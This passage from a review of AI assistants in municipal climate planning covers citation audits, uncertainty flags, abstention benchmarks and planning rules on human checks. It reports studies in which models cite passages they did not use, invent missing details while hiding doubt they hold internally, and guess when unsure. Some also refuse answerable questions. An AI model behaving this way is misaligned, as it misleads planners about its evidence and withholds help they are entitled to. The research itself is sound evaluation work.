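| Area | Administrative city, with rural land | Not stated |
| Scope | Direct emissions from fuel and cement, plus imported electricity (zero) | Not stated |
| Method | Built up from individual sources on a 1 km grid | Not stated |
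| Version | CHRED 2.0 | Not stated |

The blanks are the most useful part because a planner can see from them that these two numbers shouldn't be used to calculate a trend, and what to ask whoever supplied the second one. Huang and colleagues' system would need extra passage labels for area and scope. *About the data*, Climate TRACE's guide to its global emissions database, shows that this is feasible. The database's fields include the gas, the start and end of the period, and an ID that links an area to its exact outline on a map. A planner could check the record if it linked to the page of the original document, as *Extracting Structured Policy Information from Climate Action Plans* does for every policy.

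With the fields filled in, ordinary software can do a good deal without a language model:

- It can refuse to subtract two totals whose year, area or scope doesn't match the comparison the planner wants.
- It can convert units. Gurney and colleagues report tonnes of carbon, for example, and a tonne of carbon makes 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of CO₂.
- It can divide by population. A warning above 100 tonnes per resident would have caught Zhu and colleagues' figure for Ningbo.
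- It can remove a component that the source lists separately. Liu and Cai's 168.90 million tonnes for Beijing becomes 116.58 million without imported electricity.
- It can notice that two figures come from different versions of one source.

Figures attributed to the same source can differ, so it matters which version was used. The listing of the US cities study on the website of the standards institute NIST (Mueller, Gurney and colleagues, 2021) gives the average gap as 18.5 percent, while the published paper gives 18.3 percent. For Climate TRACE's 2024 release, EcoWatch (2024) reports 275.28 million tonnes for Shanghai and Daily Sabah reports 256 million, though both give 250 million for Tokyo. Neither outlet explains the difference. Recording the version number and download date for each figure would at least show whether the database had changed in between.

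When two sources match in every field but their values still differ, software can't decide which one to trust. Someone has to examine the methods, as Gurney and colleagues did when they found that cities had missed heating oil. Software also can't decide whether to attribute to Ningbo the fuel used by ships that serve half of eastern China. When a better method changes the latest total, a person has to decide whether to recalculate the baseline, which the GPC recommends for significant changes, and explain to the council why a number it voted on has changed.

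The law may also leave the boundary open. If section 8 of Eastmere's Climate Act doesn't specify whether "emissions" include those from imported electricity, software can calculate the 2035 ceiling both ways, as 300,000 tonnes without them and 390,000 with them. The choice of boundary affects which measures look good. Replacing gas boilers with heat pumps cuts emissions in the town but adds some at distant power stations. If the boundary excludes imported electricity, the town gets credit for the whole cut without counting the increase.

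## Audits of whether cited evidence supports the answer

A record of a figure's year, area and scope is useful only if the figure comes from the source the assistant cites. Planners can check this with an evidence list, one citation at a time. Since 2024, several research teams have run the same check on thousands of citations, mostly with software.

### Four questions about one citation

Suppose a draft climate plan for Eastmere contains the sentence "Free buses will cut car traffic by 5 percent" and cites a report on a trial in a neighbouring town. A planner could ask four questions about the citation:

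1. Does the report exist? The model may have invented it, as models have done with references in some government reports.
2. Does the report support the claim? It may be real but say only that bus trips rose by a fifth, with nothing about cars.
3. Did the system leave out better evidence? The report may indeed predict 5 percent, while a later survey in Eastmere, which the system never retrieved, shows that nearly all the new passengers used to walk.
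4. Did the model use the report? It may have written the sentence from what it learned in training, then attached the report because it mentions free buses.

An auditor can look up a cited report to find out whether it exists and what it says. But the list of citations doesn't show what evidence the model left out. The auditor also can't tell from the text whether the model used the report, because the sentence and its citation would look the same either way.

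### Climate Policy Radar's study of national laws

*Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents* (Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues, 2024) is the early work in this field. Their organisation, Climate Policy Radar, maintains a database of more than 6,000 national climate laws, policies and submissions to the UN, and they built a RAG assistant that answers questions about one document at a time. Even that is difficult because the documents are long. The 550 they sampled from all world regions averaged 80 pages, and several had more than 1,000.

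Sixteen experts from international organisations and national governments spent three weeks labelling the output of language models. The resulting dataset contains 1,138 answers, each with its question, the retrieved passages and labels from at least two people. The study evaluated answers on four dimensions:

- faithfulness to the retrieved passages
- compliance with a content policy, which requires fair and impartial answers without opinions or predictions
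- formatting, including whether the answer has proper citations
- whether the system answered the question, and whether it should have

Experts can't read every answer a public tool gives, so the team tested whether language models could judge them. The test for the content policy used 1,009 labelled examples, 157 of which violated the policy. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 96 percent of the violations, but only 54 percent of the examples it flagged were violations. Llama 3.1 had the highest accuracy, 91 percent, but missed half the violations. A judge that approved everything would have been 84 percent accurate. The team chose Gemini because a false alarm does less harm than a missed violation.

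Faithfulness was harder to judge because the experts' labels were too noisy to serve as an answer key, so the team compared five automatic judges with each other on 15,403 answers. Two judges that used versions of Llama 3 agreed poorly, with an F1 score of 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the main experiment, which covered 191,847 answers, a Llama judge gave Llama 3.1 70B's answers an average faithfulness score of 0.88, while a judge from the company Vectara gave them 0.51. Judges also tended to give higher scores to answers from their own model. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says which judge produced it.

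Juhasz and colleagues built a prototype to make answers easy to check. It shows each answer beside the passages it cites, links every sentence to its passage, and highlights the words most likely to matter. Below the answer, it shows separate verdicts from three faithfulness judges. One failed verdict signals that the user should check closely, and two or more indicate a serious problem. The team argues, surely correctly, that many people won't compare an answer with its sources if doing so takes much effort, but they did not measure whether users of this interface caught more errors.

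### Training a climate model to use its passages

Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, tried to improve the model itself. They worked on ClimateGPT, an open model that specialises in climate science. To measure faithfulness, they had GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims and check every claim against the retrieved passages:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}.$$

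Thirty percent of the claims made by the small version of ClimateGPT matched the passages it was given. The figure was still 25 percent when it answered without seeing them, so it was hardly using the passages.

Many of the model's unsupported claims stemmed from its training examples. Non-experts had written answers and listed the web pages behind them, and software had then picked one excerpt as the supporting passage. For open-ended questions, the passages supported only 43 percent of the claims in these answers. Training on such examples teaches a model to add claims that its sources don't support. When the team retrained the model without the non-experts' examples that had passages attached, its faithfulness rose to 57 percent. On questions and passages from Climate Policy Radar, it rose from 44 to 58 percent. Exercises in summarising or extracting information from a given text also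 helped, since faithfulness was only 49 percent without them.

This repair is easy and sensible, but it doesn't make ClimateGPT the best choice for a planning office. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, scored 67 percent without it, and GPT-4o scored 72 percent.

The team also compared its automatic check with 1,367 of the expert labels from Climate Policy Radar. The check agreed with the experts 86.7 percent of the time but caught only 29.5 percent of the answers they had called unfaithful. The published percentages imply that there were about 149 such answers, so a check that approved every answer would have agreed with the experts 89 percent of the time.

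One reason is that an answer passed if the passages supported more than half of its claims, so an answer with ten claims could pass with four unsupported. Another is that the labels were noisy. When Thulke's team looked at some of the disagreements, they sided with the software more often than with the experts.

The check was too strict on single claims, rejecting 79 percent of those in a different dataset that people thought the evidence supported. For example, it rejected the claim that global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction when the evidence was a passage about the "extinction or relocation of many species" in places including the Arctic. The levels of 30 and 57 percent are therefore uncertain. The improvement is more believable, because the same check scored both versions and the share of completely faithful answers, as measured by a separate detection tool, rose from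 6 to 34 percent.

### How often the cited source supports the claim

Many assistants now search the web and write long reports with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this task in *Cited but Not Verified*. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the share of cases in which the page supported the claim ranged from only 39 percent (GPT-5 Mini) to 77 percent (Claude Opus 4.5). A planner who checks only that a link opens a relevant page would miss most of these errors.

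Raising the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 reduced citation support from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better, but planners have good reason to ask several narrow questions instead of requesting one exhaustive report.

An earlier audit, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues' *DeepTRACE* (2025), put 303 questions to nine public search and research assistants. These are the results for the research assistants and for GPT-5's ordinary web search:

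| Assistant | Citations whose source supports the statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% (40.3% in the paper's text) | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

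The citation figures are probably more reliable than the figures for unsupported statements, which count only statements relevant to the question. The automatic judge classified just 12 to 23 percent of the statements from Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity as relevant, which is implausibly low for tools that answer questions. GPT-5 deep research scored 12.5 percent for unsupported statements and exactly 87.5 percent on three other measures, which is an odd coincidence. The judge's decisions about support also correlated only moderately with people's (0.62).

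GPT-5's research reports averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations per report. Even if 79 percent of those citations support their statements, about 40 would not. Nothing in the report shows which ones, so a planner would still have a lot to check.

Other audits have found both higher and lower rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. The rates differ partly because audits define support differently. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit in biomedicine, examined 4,649 citations that three Chinese models made to real sources. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4 percent of cases and partly supported it in 46.7 percent, while the remaining 15.9 percent of citations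 were to the wrong paper. Counting partial support raises the models' accuracy from 37.4 to 84.1 percent.

The scores also depend on the rules for matching citations with sentences. Onweller's software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counted uncertain cases as failures. Both rules lower the scores, but they are reasonable for a planner's purposes because a reader will also assume that a citation at the end of a paragraph covers the whole paragraph.

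Where do these errors enter? Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced them through three open research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Agents that extracted or summarised text from one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of the sampled outputs. An agent that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62 percent of its sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 85 percent of the errors in the final report arose in the agent that assembled it. About three in ten of that agent's errors were unsupported content, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. (The automatic judge agreed with people on 76 percent of 50 test sentences, so these shares are approximate.)

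Huang and colleagues' planning assistant also has a final agent that combines the other agents' work. A planner who uses such a system should check the finished report against the original passages, because the final agent may introduce errors even when the summaries it receives are correct.

### Evidence that the search missed

An assistant can cite every source correctly and still leave out the most important one. To measure omissions, researchers need a topic for which they already know all the sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tools on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier systematic review had found 102 articles that mention it. The best tool found 42 of them, and all five together found 57.

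Limited access to articles explained much of the gap. When the team logged in to a university library, one tool's count rose from 42 articles to 82 and another's from 15 to 79. Some websites blocked automated visitors even from free articles. Many older articles existed only as scanned images, so the tools could not search their text.

Planning offices have documents that can be hard for an assistant to open, such as paywalled technical standards and scans of old plans. An assistant that can't open them will answer from whatever it can open, and the answer will seem complete unless the system lists the sources it failed to reach.

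A search can also miss evidence in a document that is already in the collection. In Climate Policy Radar's tests, the best search methods placed only about 28 percent of a document's relevant passages in the top 10 results and 48 percent in the top 20. These shares are rough because an automatic judge decided which passages were relevant, and it had found only 69 percent of those that experts considered highly relevant. Missing half the passages does harm if one of them contains an exception, such as the noise limit for heat pumps in Eastmere's code, but not if they only repeat the others. Searches worked worst on documents from South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where, as Juhasz and colleagues point out, governments often have the fewest resources to read the documents themselves.

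### Citations attached afterwards

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between a citation that supports an answer and one that the model used to produce the answer. They use the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite.

To test whether a model cites the passage it relied on, researchers can ask it a question, copy a few words of its answer into a passage it did not cite, and ask again. The original evidence is still available, so a model that cited the passage it relied on should have no reason to change its citation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example from its own version of the test. A model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him.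 When the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary.

Wallat's team reported that the trap worked in up to 57 percent of cases with Command R+, a large model built for RAG. Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model and, unlike Wallat's team, included answers that did not repeat the copied words. In their tests, the trap worked in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and 3 percent on a fourth set that used other web pages. The two studies differ too much to show whether models have improved. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents whose training had rewarded correct answers, and none cited more reliably than the model they were trained from.

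The trap may exaggerate the problem, because once the copied words are in the passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to cite a passage containing the answer. But van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found related evidence inside another small model by swapping parts of its internal calculations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and the citing process could run separately from the one that produced the answer. If larger models work similarly, they may cite a passage that mentions Eastmere just because the question does.

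A planner checking one sentence needs to know whether the source supports the claim far more than whether the model used the source. If section 8 and the draft both give 2010, the draft is right however the model got there. Whether the model used the source matters when a document changes. If the council adopts a new plan with a stricter target, a model that answers from memory may give the old target and cite the new plan, because the plan has the right name and most of the right words. The citation makes the answer look up to date, and readers tend to trust an answer more when it has one.

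### When a faithful answer is wrong

Automatic faithfulness checks compare an answer with the retrieved passages and assume the passages are true, as Thulke's team acknowledge. This assumption is reasonable for measuring faithfulness, but it means that a perfect score does not show whether the source is right.

For example, if an assistant retrieves Eastmere's bylaw, which has the wrong baseline year, and answers "40 percent below 2019", its answer is completely faithful to the source but wrong. If it had only the bylaw but correctly answered "40 percent below 2010", the check would mark the claim as unsupported. The audits of web citations have the same limitation because they also compare each claim with the page it cites.

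A check can also wrongly accept 520,000 tonnes as the answer to a question about emissions from fuel burned inside the town if the note that it includes imported electricity is on another page.

People have trouble with isolated passages too. Some of Climate Policy Radar's experts needed a document's title, year or author before they could judge whether a passage was relevant. A passage may refer to "the minister", for instance, without identifying which one. Developers can give the automatic check each figure's record along with the passage, so that it can reject a superseded plan or a total with the wrong boundary.

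The bylaw would still pass the audit because it is current, legally in force and about the right town. Someone has to know that the baseline comes from section 8 of the Climate Act, and compare the bylaw with that section, to find the mistake.

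## Tests of uncertainty flags and abstention

An uncertainty flag on Eastmere's baseline year would give the planner a reason to open section 8. To raise the flag, the system needs a measurable sign that the year is doubtful, which could come from the passages it retrieved or from the model's own answers.

### What a flag can rest on

The simplest method flags an answer when the search finds nothing relevant, meaning that even the closest passage has a similarity score below a set minimum. But a superseded plan easily passes this check. A stricter method has a second model judge whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this method, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult examples. The method is practical because the judge doesn't need to be given the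 right answer, but the judge would also accept Eastmere's bylaw, which clearly states a baseline year.

Software can also extract the answer each passage gives and flag any disagreement. This fails when several documents have copied the same mistake, and models often misclassify the type of conflict. In one fact-checking contest, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

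Another option is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Joren's team asked commercial models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. With open models, which are cheaper to run, they generated 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence is calibrated if about 90 percent of the answers given with 90 percent confidence are right. But calibration alone doesn't make a useful flag. If 8 percent of a plan's figures are wrong, a model that states 92 percent confidence in every figure is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which figures are wrong.

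Finally, the system can ask the same question more than once and flag answers that differ. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple version on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply these results:

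| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% | 8% |

Removing two-thirds of the wrong answers is a good result for a check that requires only a second answer. But the check can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times, and retrieval makes such mistakes more likely because both answers may rely on the same passage. For example, a model that retrieves Eastmere's bylaw will probably answer "2019" every time.

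### Do models abstain when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or outdated answers. The team made some of the questions by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems. A planner who asks "Does this heat pump comply?" without giving its noise level is asking a similar kind of question.

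Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24 percent less, on average, than comparable models without that training. They often invented details missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite answer even though their intermediate steps expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but do not report this in their answers. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

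Giving a model documents can make it answer questions when it should abstain. In Joren's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents but on only 18.6 percent with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent. Much of the drop in both models is desirable, since the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

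The models also gave the right answer in 35 to 62 percent of the cases with insufficient passages, from memory, by inference or by luck. A system that flagged every such answer would flag many correct ones. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the judgement of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's stated confidence. Among the answers that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models gave, this raised the share that were correct by 2 to 10 percent.

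Those models are from 2024 and early 2025. Some current models abstain far more, but often on the wrong questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. One version included the correct answer among the options. The other replaced it with a wrong answer, so abstaining was the only correct response.

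Abstention ranged from 0 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 percent for OpenAI's Astra when the correct answer was present. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra's rate rose by 11 points, to about 74 percent, so only 54 percent of its abstentions across the two versions were justified. Astra had the best overall score, 54.1 percent, but a model that always abstained would have scored 50 percent.

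This is partly because the questions were hard. A model that can't identify the correct answer can't detect that it is missing, so abstaining is reasonable in both versions. Still, a planner who saw only the abstentions would learn very little about which questions lacked a valid answer.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on a task closer to planning, answering questions about land-use change from satellite images. Ten models did well when the evidence was insufficient, abstaining in at least 30 of 36 runs. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8 percent of runs on questions that asked it to recognise something and had an answer, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. Astra's caution had some benefit, since Astra was right 98 percent of the time when it answered recognition questions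 that needed a map.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, shows how much models differ in their tendency to answer wrongly rather than abstain. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it answered 22 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it answered about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, and did not fully answer the rest. About a quarter of Fable's answers were therefore wrong, compared with 7 percent of Carbon's. Carbon's behaviour is preferable for figures that a planner can look up elsewhere.

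Models have clearly improved at this. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models of November 2025 scored only slightly above zero on an earlier, probably easier version of the test.

Abstention also depends on what has already been said in the conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier answer lowered abstention by 32 points for the open model Gemma. A user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 points for gpt-oss, though some of that rise may be because the model's replies that it couldn't confirm the claim counted as abstentions. Asking again in a new conversation can help a planner check whether a flag is reliable.

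### Does grading teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of hallucination to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores zero, so a model does better by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers select models and training methods partly by such scores, so they favour models that guess.

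The argument also applies to RAG, because guessing still earns a better expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that after the first stage of training a model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. In the 2026 version, they mention the contents of town meeting notes as an example.

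Their remedy is to announce a penalty $L$ for wrong answers in the question itself. Answering then pays only if

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90 percent.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on the four models in the table above. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75 and 90 percent each scored below zero, the score for never answering. A negative score at the 90 percent threshold means that fewer than 90 percent of the answers a model gave were right, so the models were overconfident even when the instructions told them exactly how sure to be before answering.

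Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a worse problem in 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent at the 75 percent threshold. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed abstention by less than one point. Abstention depended mostly on the wording, so a high rate doesn't show that a model is abstaining based on how likely it is to be right. Larger models may do better, as Kalai's four did.

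Ordinary software may apply the threshold better than the model does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as penalties rose, even when told to use their own stated confidence, and proposes that software enforce the rule instead. Moon tried a similar approach after correcting the models' confidence against questions with known answers. It beat the models' own decisions at the 50 percent threshold, but did worse than them at 75 percent when the correction came from a different set of questions. A planning office would therefore have to set its threshold using questions like its own.

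Training with penalties also has a risk. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that if a model answers nearly everything and loses points by doing so, training can push it towards answering nothing. As the model's probability of answering approaches zero, so does the training signal that would teach it to answer again.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that frequent abstention would harm the experience of ordinary users, and that working out whether an answer is certain enough takes more computing. This commercial objection may well hold for a consumer chatbot, but it is weak in a planning office. In Eastmere, leaving the baseline year blank would have required a phone call, whereas the wrong year added €18 million to the investment plan.

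Grading is probably not the only cause of hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also points to raters' preference for answers that agree with them, which new benchmarks wouldn't change. It also cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 percent but says a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The argument about incentives is convincing, and a planning office can act on it by using tests that penalise wrong answers to choose its models.

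### Sixty figures and one flag

Suppose Eastmere's draft plan contains 60 figures, 8 percent of them wrong, and an uncertainty flag marks 60 percent of the wrong figures and 10 percent of the right ones. On average, 4.8 figures are wrong and 55.2 are right, so the flag marks 2.9 wrong figures and 5.5 right ones, 8.4 in all. Of the 51.6 unflagged figures, 1.9 (3.7 percent) are wrong.

The developer can make the flag more sensitive by lowering the level of doubt that triggers it, but it will then mark more right figures too. The table assumes that the system gives every figure a doubt score, and that the scores of right and wrong figures follow two bell curves of the same width. Moving the trigger then keeps this difference constant:

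$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{share of wrong caught}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of right marked}) \approx 1.53,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The two-answer check comes out almost the same for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, so the example is realistic for a fairly good flag.

| Wrong figures caught | Right figures marked | Total flagged | Wrong and unflagged | Share of unflagged that are wrong |
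|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.2% |
| 60% | 10% | 8.4 | 1.9 | 3.7% |
| 80% | 24% | 17.1 | 1.0 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 40% | 26.4 | 0.5 | 1.4% |

Raising the flags' sensitivity from 60 to 90 percent gives the planner 18 more figures to check and finds 1.4 more errors. Checking 18 unflagged figures at random would find only about 0.7, so the more sensitive setting is worth using if the office has time for the extra checks.

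If errors occur independently, the plan has an 86 percent chance of containing at least one unflagged wrong figure at the 60 percent setting and a 38 percent chance at the 90 percent setting. The flag also doesn't reflect how much depends on a figure, so a planner should check the baseline year and the few other figures that determine the budget, whether or not they are flagged.

When a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the same flag's warnings are false. If 2 percent of the figures were wrong, the original flag would mark 6.6 figures on average, and only 0.7 of them would be errors. Planners who find that about eight out of nine flags are false may stop reading them.

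A flag also has no effect until somebody acts on it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when a system hands a doubtful case to another decision maker, what matters is the output of the whole system. If the planner corrects every wrong figure that the flag marks, the plan's error rate falls from 8 to 3.2 percent, but if the planner corrects only half of them, it falls to 5.6 percent.

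### What the flag should tell the planner

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes, please check important information" applies equally to all 60 figures. In the table's terms, it catches 100 percent of the wrong figures and falsely marks 100 percent of the right ones. Eight percent of the figures it covers are wrong, the same as in the plan as a whole, so it doesn't help the planner decide which figures to check first.

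A useful flag identifies the figure, explains what is missing or in conflict, and names someone who can settle it. For Eastmere's plan, the system might produce these:

- **Baseline year, 2019.** The bylaw gives 2019, but section 8 of the Climate Act gives 2010. Ask the town's lawyer which one applies.
- **Emissions in 2019, 520,000 tonnes.** The source doesn't state whether this includes imported electricity. Ask the office that compiled the inventory.
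- **Noise limit for heat pumps, 40 decibels.** The collection contains no amendments from this year. Ask the council clerk whether the limit has changed.

Huang and colleagues proposed untested flags that would cover part of this, since their agents are supposed to ask which accounting boundary applies when databases conflict.

A flag that shows planners which document to check has to be based on the source passages. A low confidence score or two different answers from the model can show that a figure is doubtful, but a planner can't tell from "62 percent confident" which document to open. When these are the only signs of doubt, the system should search again for that figure and report what it finds, or list the documents it searched if it finds nothing.

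## Human verification: what rules require and what experiments show

A planner who sees a flag on Eastmere's baseline year still has to read section 8. Professional rules make planners responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, whether or not a system has flagged it. The rules give much less guidance on how thorough a check should be. In experiments, people often fail to catch wrong advice.

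### What planners have to declare and check

The most specific rules come from the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals and examines local plans in England. It published its guidance on AI in September 2024 and updated it in February 2026, according to RICS Land Journal. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* requires anyone who deliberately uses AI to draft text, summarise or analyse material, or alter images to declare it. The declaration must explain what the AI did and which checks the person made, and the person must accept responsibility for the content. Spellcheckers don't have to be declared. If several experts contribute to a case, each must make a separate declaration.

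A council that uses AI to summarise residents' comments must also send the inspector the originals, because the summary may omit something that matters to the decision. This is probably the most useful rule in the guidance, since nobody can find an omission by reading the summary alone. The Inspectorate also warns that improper use of AI could count as unreasonable behaviour, for which a party may have to pay costs.

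The guidance doesn't define an adequate check. Its sample declaration for a planning agent includes the sentence "I have cross checked all of these for accuracy", which could describe a check that took five minutes or five hours. The rules apply only to cases before the Inspectorate. A climate policy in a local plan would reach an inspector, but a separate climate action plan that the council adopts by itself normally would not.

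There is little information on whether people comply with the guidance. The Planning Inspectorate's *FOI 2024046 use of AI in applications* (2024) reported no recorded AI use in one class of applications since January 2024, but the request was dated 2 October, only weeks after the guidance came out.

Members of the Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI) must also follow its code of conduct. Hand, in *IHBC's 'Professional' CPD Signpost*, explains that under the code, planners who use AI are responsible for the accuracy of their own work and, if they are managers, for their team's. They can't use AI to fill a gap in their expertise, for example on flooding or ecology, where they would normally hire a specialist. Hand also suggests asking whether the case law in an AI's answer is invented, misinterpreted or from another jurisdiction.

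The RTPI's *Professional standards guidance note 3 Accuracy* (2026) doesn't mention AI, but it is more helpful on how much to check. Members must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that information is accurate and keep a record of those steps. What is reasonable depends partly on what the information is for. In one of the note's examples, a consultant passed on a client's livestock numbers, which residents disputed, but satisfied the code by stating that they came from the client. In another, a consultant breached the code by writing that a new house would connect to the main sewer, although the road had none. The consultant could easily have checked, because other applications for the same road made this clear.

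Eastmere's baseline year is similar to the sewer example. The correct year is in a public law that the draft cites, so a planner who copied 2019 without checking the law would have a weak defence. Saying that the figure came from an AI system would probably not help much either, since Hand makes members responsible for whatever they submit.

The rules in the United States are more general. The American Institute of Certified Planners' *AICP Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2005) separates aspirational principles from enforceable rules, and its last revision, in November 2021, predates ChatGPT. In *An Open Letter to the Planning Community* (2023), board members of the American Planning Association's technology division applied the code to ChatGPT. The association's *Planning Ethics and Generative AI* builds on that letter and advises planners to use AI to improve their judgment but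 not to delegate decisions to it wholesale. The advice is sound, but it doesn't help a planner decide which of 60 figures to check.

### National and European rules

Rules for governments focus on decisions, but most planning advice comes well before a decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Green describes the 2021 version of Canada's policy as requiring federal agencies with high-risk AI systems to involve people in the process and have a person make the final decision. It would not have covered a city's planning department. Even if it had, a council could have met the requirement for a human decision by voting on its climate plan, whether or not anyone had checked the baseline year.

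The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it called human oversight "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. The version adopted in 2024 requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing, eligibility for public benefits, and safety components in the supply of heat and water, but not urban or climate planning. The Act therefore most likely doesn't require oversight of an assistant that drafts Eastmere's plan, though it could require oversight of software that decides which households qualify for help with heating bills.

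*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in US public-sector rules, from the White House's policy framework to state bills. Whether that review works depends on what reviewers do with the output.

### Who looks at the citations?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Nearly half of those who saw citations were shown random ones from other people's questions.

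Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, citations add 0.39 points and randomness subtracts 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. Judging by the published standard errors, a gain that small could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. Still, random citations, though irrelevant, did not lower trust below the level for answers with none, which is a concern in itself.

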